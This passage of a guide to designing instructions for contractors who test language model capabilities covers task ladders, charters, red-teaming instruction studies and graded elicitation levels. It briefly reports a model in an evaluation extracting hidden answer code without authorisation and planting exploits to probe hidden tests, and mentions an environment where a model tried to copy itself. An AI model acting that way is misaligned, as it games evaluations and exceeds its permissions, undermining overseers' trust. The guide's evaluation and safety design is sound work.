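> 7. *Order.* Send all ten cards at one level, then go up a level. Stop after level 32, or after a level with no successes. Do not add cards.
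> 8. *Extra help.* Return to the lowest level with fewer than eight successes. Send its ten help cards, which add a request to check every condition before answering. Record these results separately.
> 9. *Time.* You have two sessions of 90 minutes. When time runs out, note the last card you sent.
> 10. *Record.* Before opening the next card, write down the card number, the outcome and the number of conditions met. Save the transcript.

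A card at level 4 might require line 2 to have exactly nine words, line 7 to have exactly twelve words and include "lemon", and line 15 to include "ladder". A card at level 32 differs only in the number of conditions, with a required length and a required word for every line.

A contractor who reaches the top level makes 310 word counts and 310 searches for a word, before any help cards. At eight seconds per count and three per search, that takes about an hour. The work is also so tedious that an error rate of one in a hundred checks is optimistic. A simple word counter would help at levels 16 and 32, where even a careful contractor checking by eye could fail a model that made no mistakes.

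The page has a date but no forecast, because a contractor who expects failure at 32 may look harder for it. The forecast belongs in a separate note for the coordinator. In October 2026, a reasonable forecast could be that a strong model will probably pass at 8 and fail at 32, based on Eliav's figures for Claude Sonnet 5. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) also found a distinct drop for nearly all models above 15 conditions. If a new model passes at 32 on the first day, the coordinator should extend the ladder before paying for more sessions.

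### Scripts and charters

The sample guide is a script that has the contractor send fixed messages in a fixed order. Scripts produce rates that developers can compare across models and contractors. But a contractor following a script won't discover that the planner stops accounting for an allergy whenever the user switches to metric units, unless the guide's writer thought to include that switch.

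Software testers faced the same problem long before language models. Jonathan Bach and his brother James led a team that tested a large product without predefined procedures, and they needed a way to know what everyone had done. In the method described in *Session-Based Test Management* (Bach, 2000), each tester works in sessions of about 90 minutes, without email or meetings. Each session has a charter that states what to test or what problems to look for. One charter was to analyse the View menu of a map program and report areas of potential risk. The tester chose how to do it, and reported three bugs and two questions about how the program was supposed to work.

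After each session the tester hands in a sheet with the charter, the start time, notes, bugs, open questions and a rough breakdown of how the time was spent. The manager then holds a short debriefing on what happened, what the tester achieved, what got in the way, what remains and how the tester feels about it. When the team tried dropping the debriefings, the sheets became poor and the statistics meaningless. The method gives the manager a lot of work, and Bach warns that a persuasive tester could still make the work look better than it was. His figures are also useful for budgeting. He expected about three sessions per tester per day, but the average over two months was two.

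A charter for the meal planner could read: "Find out which changes in a conversation make the planner lose track of an allergy mentioned once. Spend ninety minutes on this. Never name the offending ingredient." Charters suit probing because a contractor can follow up on a surprising result right away. But Bach's article is one practitioner's account, and it doesn't compare charters with scripts. Two of his rules also need changing for capability work.

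Bach's testers abandon a session if they can't get anywhere and start another. In probing, a session in which nothing works is evidence about the model, so the contractor has to record the failed attempts before moving on. Bach's manager also rewrites the charter afterwards if the tester spent the session on something else. That does little harm when the result is a bug that anyone can reproduce. But a contractor who tries thirty things with a model will probably see some accidental pattern, and if the manager then rewrites the charter to fit it, the pattern will look like a prediction that came true. It is better to keep the original charter and write a new one for the unexpected pattern.

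Charters and scripts work best in sequence. A few chartered sessions show which changes seem to matter, and the guide writer turns the most promising ones into cards. Contractors then run fresh scripted attempts to measure how often each change causes a failure. The failure rate should come only from these scripted attempts, since contractors pursued the earlier attempts because they looked interesting.

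### Two guides for non-specialists

NIST's *ARIA Red Teamer Orientation* is an eleven-slide guide for people who try to make applications fail. Its best idea is to use harmless scenarios as stand-ins for risky ones. In one of its three scenarios, the application has to keep TV spoilers secret, and the testers try to make it reveal them. Anyone who watches television can recognise a spoiler, and a leak harms nobody, yet the task has the same structure as protecting sensitive information. A capability guide can borrow this idea, because it also works when testers aren't trying to make the model fail. But a model that keeps a season finale secret may not keep a customer's address secret, so somebody has to test separately whether the results carry over.

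NIST clearly divides the work between testers, who study the "redlines" that define safe and unsafe behaviour for each application, and assessors, who judge the outputs. Testers therefore don't have to mark their own work. In its slides, NIST encourages testers to try scenarios several times but sets no time limit or stopping rule. It also lists the success rate of attempts as a measure without defining an attempt. If one tester counts a twelve-message conversation as one attempt and another counts it as twelve, a single success gives rates of 100% and 8%.

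CogBench is a collection of experiments on language models, and its organisers wrote instructions for cognitive scientists who may never have prompted a model. Contributors choose a published human experiment, describe it on a form, turn it into a prompt, try the prompt out and add any further thoughts. They must state in advance how people's responses should differ between conditions, and the organisers then check models' responses against this prediction. Contributors also ask the model to answer in a fixed form, such as a single number from 1 to 7.

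Contributors sensibly check whether the prompt produces answers in the requested format and whether those answers vary with the input. The organisers tell them that it doesn't matter whether the answers resemble human ones. This is a useful safeguard, because a contributor who kept adjusting the prompt until the model behaved like a person would be deciding the test's result in advance.

CogBench mostly leaves contributors to judge validity, meaning whether a task measures what it is supposed to. Models have no reaction times comparable to a person's, so the organisers suggest asking for a confidence rating instead, or checking whether the model gets wrong the items that slow people down. Where an experiment shows people a word for a fraction of a second, contributors can surround the word with unrelated text. Either replacement may measure something else. A cognitive scientist has a fair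 chance of noticing this, but a contractor without that training doesn't, so a contractor's guide should provide the replacement, with a control to show that it works. The instructions also don't specify how many times to try a prompt or how large a difference confirms a prediction.

### Limits for models with tools

A model that can run code or send email can do more damage during a test than one that can only write text, because it can act on other people's systems. During METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted, without authorisation, hidden source code that detailed the expected answer to its task. In another task, it put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests. Specialists built that evaluation, and a contractor testing a planner that can order groceries may have much less protection.

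The limits should therefore state what the model may access and do, in terms a contractor can check. For the planner, they could allow one test account, one folder of invented recipes and two listed shops in demonstration mode, and forbid messages to real people. A ceiling on spending and running time is also useful. The coordinator should enforce as many of these limits as possible in software, since a written instruction only works if the model follows it.

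*Unfinished-Bench* places the same rule either in the user's instruction or only in a document that the model has to consult, and compares the results. In both cases the user has no authority to lift the rule. A guide should state where each limit appears, and contractors should not move a limit or waive it when the model asks. Otherwise two contractors may report different behaviour because they ran different tests.

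The stop-and-report rule has to be short enough to follow under pressure:

> Press the stop button at once if the model opens, changes or contacts anything outside the list, uses a password you did not give it, or tries to get around a block. Do not argue with the model or ask it to undo anything. Save the transcript, write down the time and call the coordinator. Do not try again until the coordinator agrees.

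Contractors may hesitate to stop a run that is about to succeed, so the guide should promise full pay for stopped sessions. The attempt is recorded as a breach, with a note of whether the model had completed the task. It doesn't count as a success, because the test is of what the model can do within the limits.

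## How the wording of a guide changes what is found

Two guides can share a task, success criterion and limits and still produce different findings, for example because only one contains sample messages. Psychologists call this a framing effect, meaning that people respond differently to the same problem depending on how it is presented. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. 72% chose one programme when it was described as certain to save 200 people, but only 22% chose it when it was described as one under which 400 would certainly die.

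Feffer and colleagues looked for a similar effect in red-teaming instructions. They collected 228 works, 38 involving human red-teamers and 190 describing automated methods, and identified thirteen ways the instructions differed. Five concern the text itself: how narrow a domain it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples, whether it defines harm, and what it permits and forbids. The other eight mostly concern the exercise: the participants' expertise, their role, their pay, whether they work simultaneously, the system they test and how they access it, the method for judging outputs, the format of reports, and the limits on time and resources.

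Instructions range from one line to several hundred words. Engagements last from thirty minutes to two weeks, and pay ranges from $38 for a short session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work. Two exercises can therefore test the same system for the same harm with instructions that have almost nothing in common. The variety may be greater still, because the review could cover only published material, and some organisations withhold their instructions to prevent misuse.

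### The simulation

The researchers then varied only the instructions. They took five texts written for human red-teamers by Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each text for three domains of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets of instructions. The least detailed version named only the domain, the next named a subdomain, and the most detailed added a specific example of the harm.

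The same language model followed each set to produce 100 prompts. These failed when sent unrefined, so an automatic procedure refined them. The researchers sent the resulting 4,500 prompts to five target models, making 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable data. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored each response from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success for the red-teamer.

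| Property of the instructions | Success rates |
|---|---|
| Specificity | domain only 18.3%, subdomain 16.1%, subdomain and specific harm 17.3% |
| Length | short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Examples | with 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | with 15.1%, without 18.7% |

The dip at the middle level of specificity appeared only for psychological harm, where the rates were 20.7%, 16.0% and 22.7%. In the other two domains, the rates fell with each added detail, from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. More detail can focus a prober on a productive area or confine it to one that the target handles well. A guide that has contractors test "nut allergies" instead of "dietary restrictions" carries the same risk, since the planner may be unusually careful about nuts.

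Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions leave the prober free to use what it already knows and long ones give it plenty of material, while medium-length ones restrict it without helping much. This is a guess made after seeing the results. Whether short or long instructions rank higher also depends on the analysis, since long ones had the higher raw rate but short ones did better once the statistical model adjusted for the other influences. These figures don't justify recommending a particular word count.

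### How much the instructions mattered

The statistical model used odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The variance was 0.074 between target models, 0.046 between domains and 0.021 between the five source texts. A typical shift (one standard deviation) multiplies the odds by 1.31 for the target model, 1.24 for the domain and 1.16 for the source text. From a success rate of 17%, these shifts would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19%. The figure for source texts excludes variation already accounted for by examples and definitions in the statistical model.

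Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model. That holds for the five downloadable models they tested. When they added a commercial frontier model, the variance between targets rose from 0.074 to 3.035. A typical shift then multiplies or divides the odds by 5.7, enough to move a rate of 17% up to 54% or down to 3.5%. Wording is therefore unlikely to hide the difference between a very weak model and a very strong one, but it could easily account for a small improvement between two versions of the same model. A developer who revises the guide between versions can't tell whether the guide or the model caused the improvement.

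The four properties in the table together explained about 6% of the variance in outcomes, and adding the target, domain and source text raised this to 10%. These percentages make the effects look smaller than they are. The success rate with examples was 1.5 times the rate without them, but that difference accounts for less than 1% of the variance between individual attempts because most attempts fail either way. The instructions may therefore matter a great deal to someone comparing success rates, even though they barely help to predict a single attempt.

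### Would contractors react the same way?

The probers in these simulations were language models, and the researchers say their results can't replace a study of people. Some of the proposed explanations wouldn't apply to contractors. For example, definitions of harm may have lowered the success rate by triggering refusals, but a contractor won't refuse to work after reading a definition of "meets every condition". The narrowing effect of detail is more likely to apply, because it doesn't depend on the prober being a model or trying to make the target misbehave.

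The evidence also varies in quality. The researchers assigned the domain and the level of detail, so comparisons between those groups are experimental. They only recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards. Only the Anthropic and AISI texts contained examples, and only the Meta and AISI texts defined harm. The texts also differed in many other ways. Gray Swan's, for instance, addressed professionals who test computer systems. If examples made no difference, the two texts that had them would still have a one in ten chance of being the two most successful, and running more attempts with the same five texts wouldn't change that.

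A second run confirms this weakness. With a frontier model as the prober, the effects of examples (*p* = 0.083) and definitions (*p* = 0.182) were no longer statistically significant. They became significant again when the researchers dropped the term for the source text from the analysis. The researchers did this because examples and definitions never vary within a text, so the analysis struggles to separate their effects from those of the text itself. But without that term, the analysis could attribute to examples an effect of something else in the same text. Length, the strongest predictor in the main analysis, had no significant effect when the researchers analysed the frontier target on its own (*p* = 0.33).

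Finally, one model judged every response, and a different judge might have produced quite different rates. A guide writer can reasonably conclude that wording may change a success rate by several percentage points. Studies of people are better evidence of whether examples or definitions would raise or lower the rate for contractors.

### What people copy from examples

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined the instructions given to crowdworkers who wrote the questions for 14 benchmarks of language understanding. The instructions contained a task description and, on average, 8.4 examples. For each benchmark, the researchers identified by hand the most frequent word pattern in the examples. On average, that pattern appeared in 72.7% of the examples and about 60% of the questions the crowdworkers wrote.

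One benchmark tests models on how long everyday events take. All three examples in its instructions began with "how long", and so did about 88% of the questions in its test set, although "for how much time" or "what is the duration of" would have worked too. Having more examples didn't necessarily prevent this kind of repetition. Five benchmarks had relatively many examples, yet the pattern in those examples was even more common among the crowdworkers' questions.

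Some of this overlap would have occurred anyway, because several of the patterns are as general as "what" followed by "is", "did" or "might", and a large share of English questions begin that way. Parmar and colleagues reply that benchmarks for similar tasks have different dominant patterns, each matching its own instructions. They also had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. For one task, the dominant pattern appeared in 68% of questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. For the other, it appeared in 32% and 8%. Students who saw no examples also used about twice as many different patterns. With so few participants, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the differences are large and consistent.

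This evidence applies to probing more directly than the red-teaming simulations do, because the writers were people and nobody had asked them to make a model fail. However, it does not cover conversations with a model. A contractor who gets an unexpected reply has a reason to depart from the example, so copying probably affects opening messages most.

The copied patterns also affected the scores. Smaller models trained on the full data scored 56.4 on questions with the pattern and 52.4 on the rest, while larger models scored 54.8 and 53.4. Even the larger models were tiny by current standards, and all of them had trained on questions with the same pattern, so a current chat model may show no gap. But if every contractor opens with "Plan a week of dinners for a family with a nut allergy", nobody learns how the planner responds to someone who mentions the allergy in passing.

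### How the question shapes the verdict

Wording also affects people who only judge text. Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues (2023), in *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations*, had crowdworkers label how neighbouring sentences relate. If one sentence reports Caesar's assassination and the next a new series of civil wars, the second may describe a result of the first or simply another event. In one version, workers inserted a linking phrase such as "consequently" or "in addition". In the other, they wrote a question that one of the sentences answers, starting from a phrase such as "What is the result of". In each version, ten workers labelled each of about 1,200 sentence pairs.

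After the researchers removed labels that only one worker had chosen, the two versions shared at least one label for 88% of the pairs, but had identical sets of labels for only 6%. Each version led workers to favour certain labels. Among the 602 pairs that experts had also labelled, the linking-phrase version produced "result" 187 times where the experts had not used it, compared with 110 times for the question version. For "contrast", the linking-phrase version did so 39 times and the question version 84 times. Different people worked on the two versions, which may explain some of the gap, but Pyatkin and colleagues traced much of it to the wording. Workers seem to have misread questions that began "After what" and put events in the wrong order. Neither version made clear that the label had to cover the two whole sentences, so some workers labelled a relation within one of them.

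Relations between sentences are often ambiguous, but a count of nine words is either right or wrong. The result therefore matters less for a strict success criterion than for questions such as why the planner failed. If the form offers only "forgot the allergy" and "misunderstood the allergy", contractors will choose one of them, even when the planner didn't know that satay contains peanuts. An open question would let them give the real reason.

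The researchers also calculated the effect of using the cheaper linking-phrase version for everything and then replacing its "result" labels with those from the question version. The share of pairs with at least one label matching the experts' would rise from 85.3% to 91.3% for Wikipedia texts, and from 56.9% to 59.6% for newspaper texts. A coordinator who knows that contractors overuse one answer on the form can similarly ask them a differently worded question about only the cases where they gave that answer.

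### Generating instructions to spread coverage

If contractors follow the examples they see, a guide writer can use this to direct them to different parts of the task. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) did this for red-teaming. A program filled in a template with randomly chosen values for the rule the model should break, how adversarial to be, the kind of use to imitate and, for some rules, a demographic group. The red-teamers chose the topic themselves, with random suggestions if they wanted them. In January 2024, 225 people produced 8,360 conversations this way.

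To check coverage, the researchers mapped samples of these conversations by meaning, together with two earlier red-teaming collections and a set of real conversations that users had flagged. They divided the map into twenty clusters. The three largest clusters for the STAR conversations concerned gender bias, racism and medical topics, which the instructions had targeted. The earlier collections had more open instructions, and their conversations concentrated on themes that nobody had singled out, such as passwords.

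The generated instructions clearly directed people's attention, but the evidence that they increased overall breadth is weak. By the paper's counts, the three largest clusters held 56% of the STAR conversations, compared with 52% and 43% for the two earlier collections. The collections also came from different people testing different models, and Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run a controlled comparison. Within the targeted area, conversations were spread fairly evenly across race and gender, except where the researchers couldn't recruit enough people from a group to judge the results.

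The method adapts easily to capability work. For the meal planner, the parameters could be four dietary restrictions, two points at which the user mentions the restriction, three later changes to the plan and two styles of writing. That makes 48 combinations, one of which might read:

> Plan a week of dinners. Mention once, *in your first message*, that a guest has *coeliac disease*. Halfway through, change *the budget*. Write *short, plain messages*. Choose the occasion and the dishes yourself.

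It is better to shuffle the 48 combinations and use them all before repeating any than to draw each one independently. If a program draws 96 instructions independently at random, about six combinations will probably never appear, but going through the full set twice uses each one exactly twice. The 96 attempts then include 24 for each restriction, 32 for each change and 48 for each style, so the developer can study all of these without collecting separate data.

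Studying combinations can reveal failures that separate tests miss, but it takes more attempts. In the STAR data, race and gender taken separately didn't fully explain when the model produced hateful or stereotyped content, and including their combinations improved the fit significantly. A planner might similarly handle coeliac disease and budget changes well separately but fail when both occur. The developer needs 240 attempts to test every pairing of a restriction with a change 20 times, and 960 to do the same for all 48 full combinations. Weidinger and colleagues also limited themselves to five parameters because people can only keep so much in mind. They suggest that specialists, who may find the instructions restrictive, treat them as starting points.

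### When raters disagree

Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and explain their ratings in writing. If the ratings were two or more steps apart, a third person read the conversation and both explanations, then gave their own rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings and explanations. In the explanations they examined, these arbitrators usually weighed both arguments instead of simply siding with one rater. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

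The explanations show where the guide is unclear. Raters disagreed about whether a fictional story containing stereotypes counted as promoting them, and about conversations in which the model first kept to the rule and later broke it. A sentence in the instructions could settle either question. Other disagreements came from the raters' own experience. For rules on hate speech and stereotypes, raters who belonged to the targeted group found a violation in 45% of conversations. Raters outside the group found one in 38% or 39% according to the paper's tables, though its text gives 30%. Better wording probably wouldn't remove that difference, and averaging the ratings would hide it.

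A capability guide needs a different rule for when to get a third opinion. On the four-point scale, "probably broke" and "probably didn't break" are only one step apart, so two people could reach opposite verdicts without anyone reviewing the case. When the verdict is success or failure, a third person should review any disagreement. The coordinator should calculate agreement from the first two verdicts only, because the third person has read the earlier arguments and isn't independent.

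### What to put in the guide and what to leave out

Almost every guide should include examples of how to judge an answer, showing a clear success, a clear failure and a borderline case with its ruling. Contractors should all apply the criterion in the same way, so it is good if they copy these examples, and everyone should get the same ones.

Examples of what to send to the model are riskier, and whether to include them depends on the purpose of the session. If contractors paste in prepared cards, as in the sample guide, they don't need any. If the session tests whether a known technique brings out a capability, the guide should demonstrate the technique in full, since contractors who misapply it would make the model look less capable than it is. If the session explores how the model behaves across a wide range of requests, contractors should begin without examples. They can spend the first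 half on their own ideas, save the transcripts, and then open a page of examples. That way the examples can't reduce the variety of the first half, but they still help contractors who have run out of ideas.

If contractors see sample messages, they shouldn't all see the same ones, or their results may agree only because they all asked in the same way. Parmar and colleagues recommend keeping a growing pool of diverse examples and showing each person a different random selection. From a pool of twelve examples in four styles, each contractor could receive three, each in a different style. The coordinator should add examples that differ from the existing ones, because a pool that grows by copying popular messages will soon repeat the same pattern. The record should state which examples each contractor saw, because if only those who saw a metric-units example report trouble with metric units,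 the others probably never tried them.

To have an 80% chance of detecting that an example changes the success rate, even by as much as 14.4% against 21.7%, a guide writer needs about 430 attempts with each version of the guide. Most projects can't run that many. Counting how many opening messages resemble an example takes far less data, and a few dozen transcripts are enough to reveal copying on the scale that Parmar and colleagues found.

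The guide should usually withhold the result that the developer expects, as the sample guide does with its forecast. None of these studies tested what happens when contractors know the expected result. The closest evidence is the framing research that Feffer and colleagues review. According to that research, people can design a frame to draw out the response they want, and frames persuade more when their source is credible. Contractors have good reason to consider the developer who pays them credible. If they expect a new model to do better than the old one, they may give the new model another chance after a doubtful answer. Calling the models A and B avoids this with almost no effort.

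Sometimes a contractor has to know the hypothesis, for instance when the task in their charter is to find out whether metric units make the planner stop accounting for an allergy. The coordinator can then give the follow-up to other contractors, with a shuffled mix of metric and imperial cards and no explanation of why the units vary. The coordinator should tell them at the start that the guide leaves something out, and can explain what it was afterwards. The coordinator should never withhold information that affects safety or the limits on a session.

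The developer should publish the guide with the result. Feffer and colleagues argue that a success rate can't be interpreted without the instructions contractors followed, and that finding few problems is evidence about the instructions as well as the model. For capabilities, this matters most when the result is negative. A finding that the planner can't keep track of an allergy means little if the guide never told contractors to try reminding the planner about it. Readers also need the version of the guide, the sample messages, the number of attempts for each combination of parameters, and what contractors knew about the expected result.

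Publication conflicts with Barnes's advice to keep test prompts secret if necessary, so that developers can't train on them. A developer can mostly resolve this by publishing the guide and a few retired cards while keeping the current cards private. If the guide must also stay private, a description along the thirteen dimensions would at least let readers judge whether two results are comparable.

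## Teaching non-specialists to get the best out of a model

People new to language models often fail to get the best out of them. *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) studied how people without AI expertise wrote prompts using a prototype chatbot design tool. Participants tried changes as they thought of them instead of testing systematically. They also overgeneralised, and expected a model to respond to instructions as a person would. Someone with these habits might see one reminder fail on a meal-planning chatbot and decide that reminders don't help.

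That study dates from the GPT-3 period, when models handled clumsy wording badly, so it is weak evidence of how often a beginner would fail today. But better models don't remove the habits it describes, because those habits are people's own.

In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), sixteen people asked language models for help with software. One of them thought the model worked the "same as a search engine". Another typed in keywords from the task and needed several rounds of clarification. Two participants broke the task down, prompted the model step by step, and got the output they wanted. This is weak evidence for breaking tasks down, because those two may have been better at the whole exercise. Participants called the prompting guidelines "not necessary" and "not useful", because it was faster to keep changing their own prompts. Contractors will probably skip a page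 of tips too, so the guide should make each technique a step they carry out and record.

Random sampling also makes it harder to learn from experience. If a model succeeds half the time whatever the wording, a beginner who rewords the prompt after each failure will see the new wording "work" half the time. However, *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's point of view, reports that detailed specifications, suitable constraints and follow-up messages can improve answers considerably. Contractors can use all three, provided the follow-up messages don't reveal the answer.

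### What a four-hour course can and can't do

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) trained 153 people with little laboratory experience to use language models. The four-hour course covered good practice and prompt writing, with interactive exercises but no examples from the study. They then randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. Everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks for up to eight weeks.

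Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The researchers had planned the trial around rates of about 40% and 19%. With so few completions, the result is compatible with models cutting the completion rate to a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half. People with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (*p* = 0.059).

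The transcripts show that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but struggled when the model had to analyse DNA sequences and recommend materials, which it often got wrong. As a result, participants with models requested materials sooner than the others, but were about equally likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or think of the next question.

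Participants' use of the models also ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens each, and 40% never uploaded an image. The researchers suspect that using the models well takes more skill than participants gained from the course and their own practice. Yet heavy users did no better at cell culture than light users, and both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. This may be because text is a poor way to teach manual skills.

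Everyone took the course, so the trial can't show what the course added. It also didn't measure guided probing. The participants wanted to finish laboratory work, and nobody gave them a sequence of techniques to try or a rule for judging the model's answers. But general training followed by weeks of free practice didn't reliably make the novices effective users. A guide can supply two things they lacked, a criterion for spotting wrong answers and a prepared next message.

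### Seven levels of help

In the procedure below, each elicitation level changes the plain request in one way. The guide writer prepares all the messages in advance. The contractor uses the same model, ten task cards and success criterion at every level, and starts each attempt in a new conversation.

| Level | What to change | What to hold fixed | Attempts | Help that gives away the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
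| 1. Plain request | Ask as an ordinary user would. | Default settings, no tools | 10, one per card | Any fact that isn't on the card |
| 2. Clarified request | State the format and what counts as a finished answer. | The facts and rules on the card | 10 | A warning about the hardest part of this card |
| 3. Worked example | Put one solved case before the request. | Level 2 wording, one example for all cards | 10 | An example whose solution also fits the card |
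| 4. Decomposition | Split the request into steps. | Level 2 facts and rules, the same steps for all cards | 10 | A step that makes a choice for the model, or corrects it |
| 5. Resampling | Send the request five times per card. | Level 2 wording and settings | 50 | Picking the best answer with knowledge that a user wouldn't have |
| 6. Longer reasoning | Raise the reasoning setting or, if there is none, ask for working before the answer. | Level 2 wording, no tools | 10 | Stopping the model to correct its working |
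| 7. Tools | Switch on one tool. | Level 2 wording, default reasoning setting | 10 | A tool that contains the answer or a ready-made method |

Levels 3 to 7 each add only one change to level 2. If the contractor added an example, steps and longer reasoning together, a success would show only that the combination was enough. If no single level reaches the threshold, the contractor can run one more set of ten that combines the changes that seemed to help.

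How many levels to test depends on the question. A developer who wants to know how little help users need can stop at the first level with eight successes in ten. Someone who intends to report that the model can't do the task has to test all seven, which takes 110 attempts, or about five and a half hours at three minutes each.

Reporting only the best result from several levels of help overstates a model's ability, just as keeping only the best of several sets does. If a model succeeds half the time whatever help it gets, at least one of six independent sets of ten will have eight or more successes about 29% of the time. The contractor should therefore retest the best-scoring level on unused cards.

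NAAIMES, an international network of public bodies that evaluate AI, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya, gives the same warning in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It calls adjusting prompts on the items used for the final result one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends setting aside two to five items for exploration and, as a starting point, using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, but says the number of items matters more than the percentages.

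A contractor project compares only a few prepared messages, so it can reverse those proportions. With 33 cards, the guide writer can use three to write the messages, ten to compare levels and twenty for the final test.

### A seating plan at each level

The task here is to seat guests at a lunch. One card reads:

> Ana, Ben, Cal, Dee, Eve, Finn, Gus, Hal, Ida, Jo, Kit and Lou are coming to lunch. There are three tables with four seats each. Ana sits with Ben, Gus with Dee, and Kit with Lou. Cal does not sit with Dee. Lou does not sit with Eve. Finn sits with neither Ana nor Gus. Hal sits with Ida or Jo, but not both. Eve is at table 1.

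An attempt succeeds if every guest has exactly one seat, each table has four guests and all eight rules hold. The contractor can check this in about a minute without knowing a solution. Of the 34,650 possible plans, 44 meet every rule, so a random plan has about a 1 in 790 chance of succeeding.

A strong reasoning model would probably solve this card at level 1, so the coordinator would need to add more guests and rules. The example therefore uses a small model for phones with an optional reasoning setting. The results are invented to show how to read them.

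At level 1, the contractor adds "Can you do a seating plan for this?" and the model succeeds on two of ten cards. In four of the failures, it gives tips on seating guests instead of a plan.

At level 2, the message now asks for a finished plan with all twelve names and states that every rule must hold. The tips disappear, and four attempts succeed. Adding "Be careful with Finn" would have pointed the model to a guest who has two people to avoid.

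At level 3, the model gets a solved example for a different lunch, and five of ten attempts succeed. This is no evidence that the example helped, because a model with a true success rate of 40% would succeed at least five times in ten about 37% of the time. The guide writer also has to check that the model can't produce a valid plan just by copying the example's layout and putting the card's guests in the corresponding seats.

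At level 4, the contractor sends three messages per attempt. In the first, the contractor asks the model to list who must sit together and who must sit apart; in the second, to assign everyone to tables; and in the third, to check each rule and give the finished plan. The contractor sends the third message even if the plan already looks right. Seven attempts succeed, which would happen only about 5% of the time if the true success rate were 40%.

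Helpful contractors can do the most damage when they break a task into steps. The prompt "Now put Kit and Lou with Ana and Ben" raises the chance that a random plan succeeds from one in 790 to one in 26, even though it sounds like another step.

*Level 5.* The contractor sends the level 2 request five times for each card. Of the 50 attempts, 21 succeed, and eight of the ten cards have at least one success. The success rate per attempt has hardly changed, but a host who checks each plan and asks up to five times would usually get a valid one. As NAAIMES points out, counting a card as solved after any success measures something different from the average success rate, so the report needs both figures.

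*Level 6.* With the reasoning setting on high, nine attempts succeed, but each takes longer. In its tests of hacking tasks, AISI accounts for this by dividing the total cost of all attempts by the number of successes. By this measure, if each attempt takes three minutes at level 5 and four at level 6, a valid plan takes about seven minutes with resampling and between four and five with longer reasoning.

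At level 7, the contractor returns reasoning to its default setting and lets the model run code. The model writes a program that searches through the possible plans, and all ten attempts succeed. This result applies to the model with a code tool. If the contractor had supplied the search program, the attempts would mostly have tested the contractor.

Decomposition fell one short of the threshold, and the developer's app won't include a code tool, so the contractor repeats level 6 on the twenty unused cards. Sixteen of the twenty attempts succeed, with a 95% confidence interval from about 56% to 94%. The fall from 90% to 80% is unsurprising, since the contractor chose level 6 partly for its high score. The developer can now report that, with reasoning on high and no tools, the model seated twelve guests under eight rules on 16 of 20 new cards, compared with 2 of 10 for a plain request at default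 settings.

Contractors should practise the procedure before they use it on an open question. METR advises researchers to check their whole elicitation procedure on a reference model whose score they can roughly predict. A coordinator can check contractors the same way by giving them a task that a familiar model fails at level 1 but passes at level 4. A contractor who reports that the model can't do the task has probably skipped a step or changed a message.

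### ARC's contractors

In the seating example, the contractor found a level that worked. When every level fails, someone has to decide whether the model can't do the task or nobody has found the right approach. ARC's 2022 project had a method for deciding this.

*Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (Barnes, 2022) advertised for three to ten contractors to join the three or four contractors and interns Barnes already had, at $50 an hour for at least twenty hours a week. Contractors used a web interface to run something like a text-based game, in which the model tried to earn money and copy itself. They played the environment, telling the model what happened after each action. They also suggested good actions, judged the model's suggestions and gave reasons. Many steps needed some computer skills, but a contractor without them could work with one who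 had them.

In the other part of the job, two sides argued. One side looked for steps that were essential to the model's success and very hard for current models, whatever prompting or supporting software they had. The other side tried to show that the model could avoid such a step, or could do it with the right prompt, fine-tuning or an automated helper routine.

This exchange tests a claim that a model can't do something by giving someone the job of disproving it. A contractor who has just watched a model fail fifty times has little reason to try another approach, but an opponent does. Naming the step also makes the claim specific enough to test. "The phone model can't plan events" is too vague to refute, but the results at level 6 would refute the claim that "without tools, the phone model can't seat twelve guests under eight rules in eight cases out of ten."

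A better prompt refutes the claim that a model can't do a step more clearly than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning may have taught the model the skill. If the model can avoid the step, the claim may still be true, but it no longer supports the larger conclusion. For example, a host who puts all twelve guests at one long table doesn't need a seating plan, so it doesn't matter if the model is bad at making one.

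A helper routine may pass text from one request to the next, but if it also picks out the rules that the model has broken, it is doing part of the task. The two sides should agree on the limits for helper routines, and on the success criterion, before the attempted refutation begins.

Surviving a weak opponent is only weak evidence for a claim, so the record should give the opponent's methods and hours, as in "survived six hours of attempts by one contractor using levels 1 to 6". It should also give the date, because methods can improve quickly. One of Barnes's interns wrote that the team found better ways to do something "pretty much every day".

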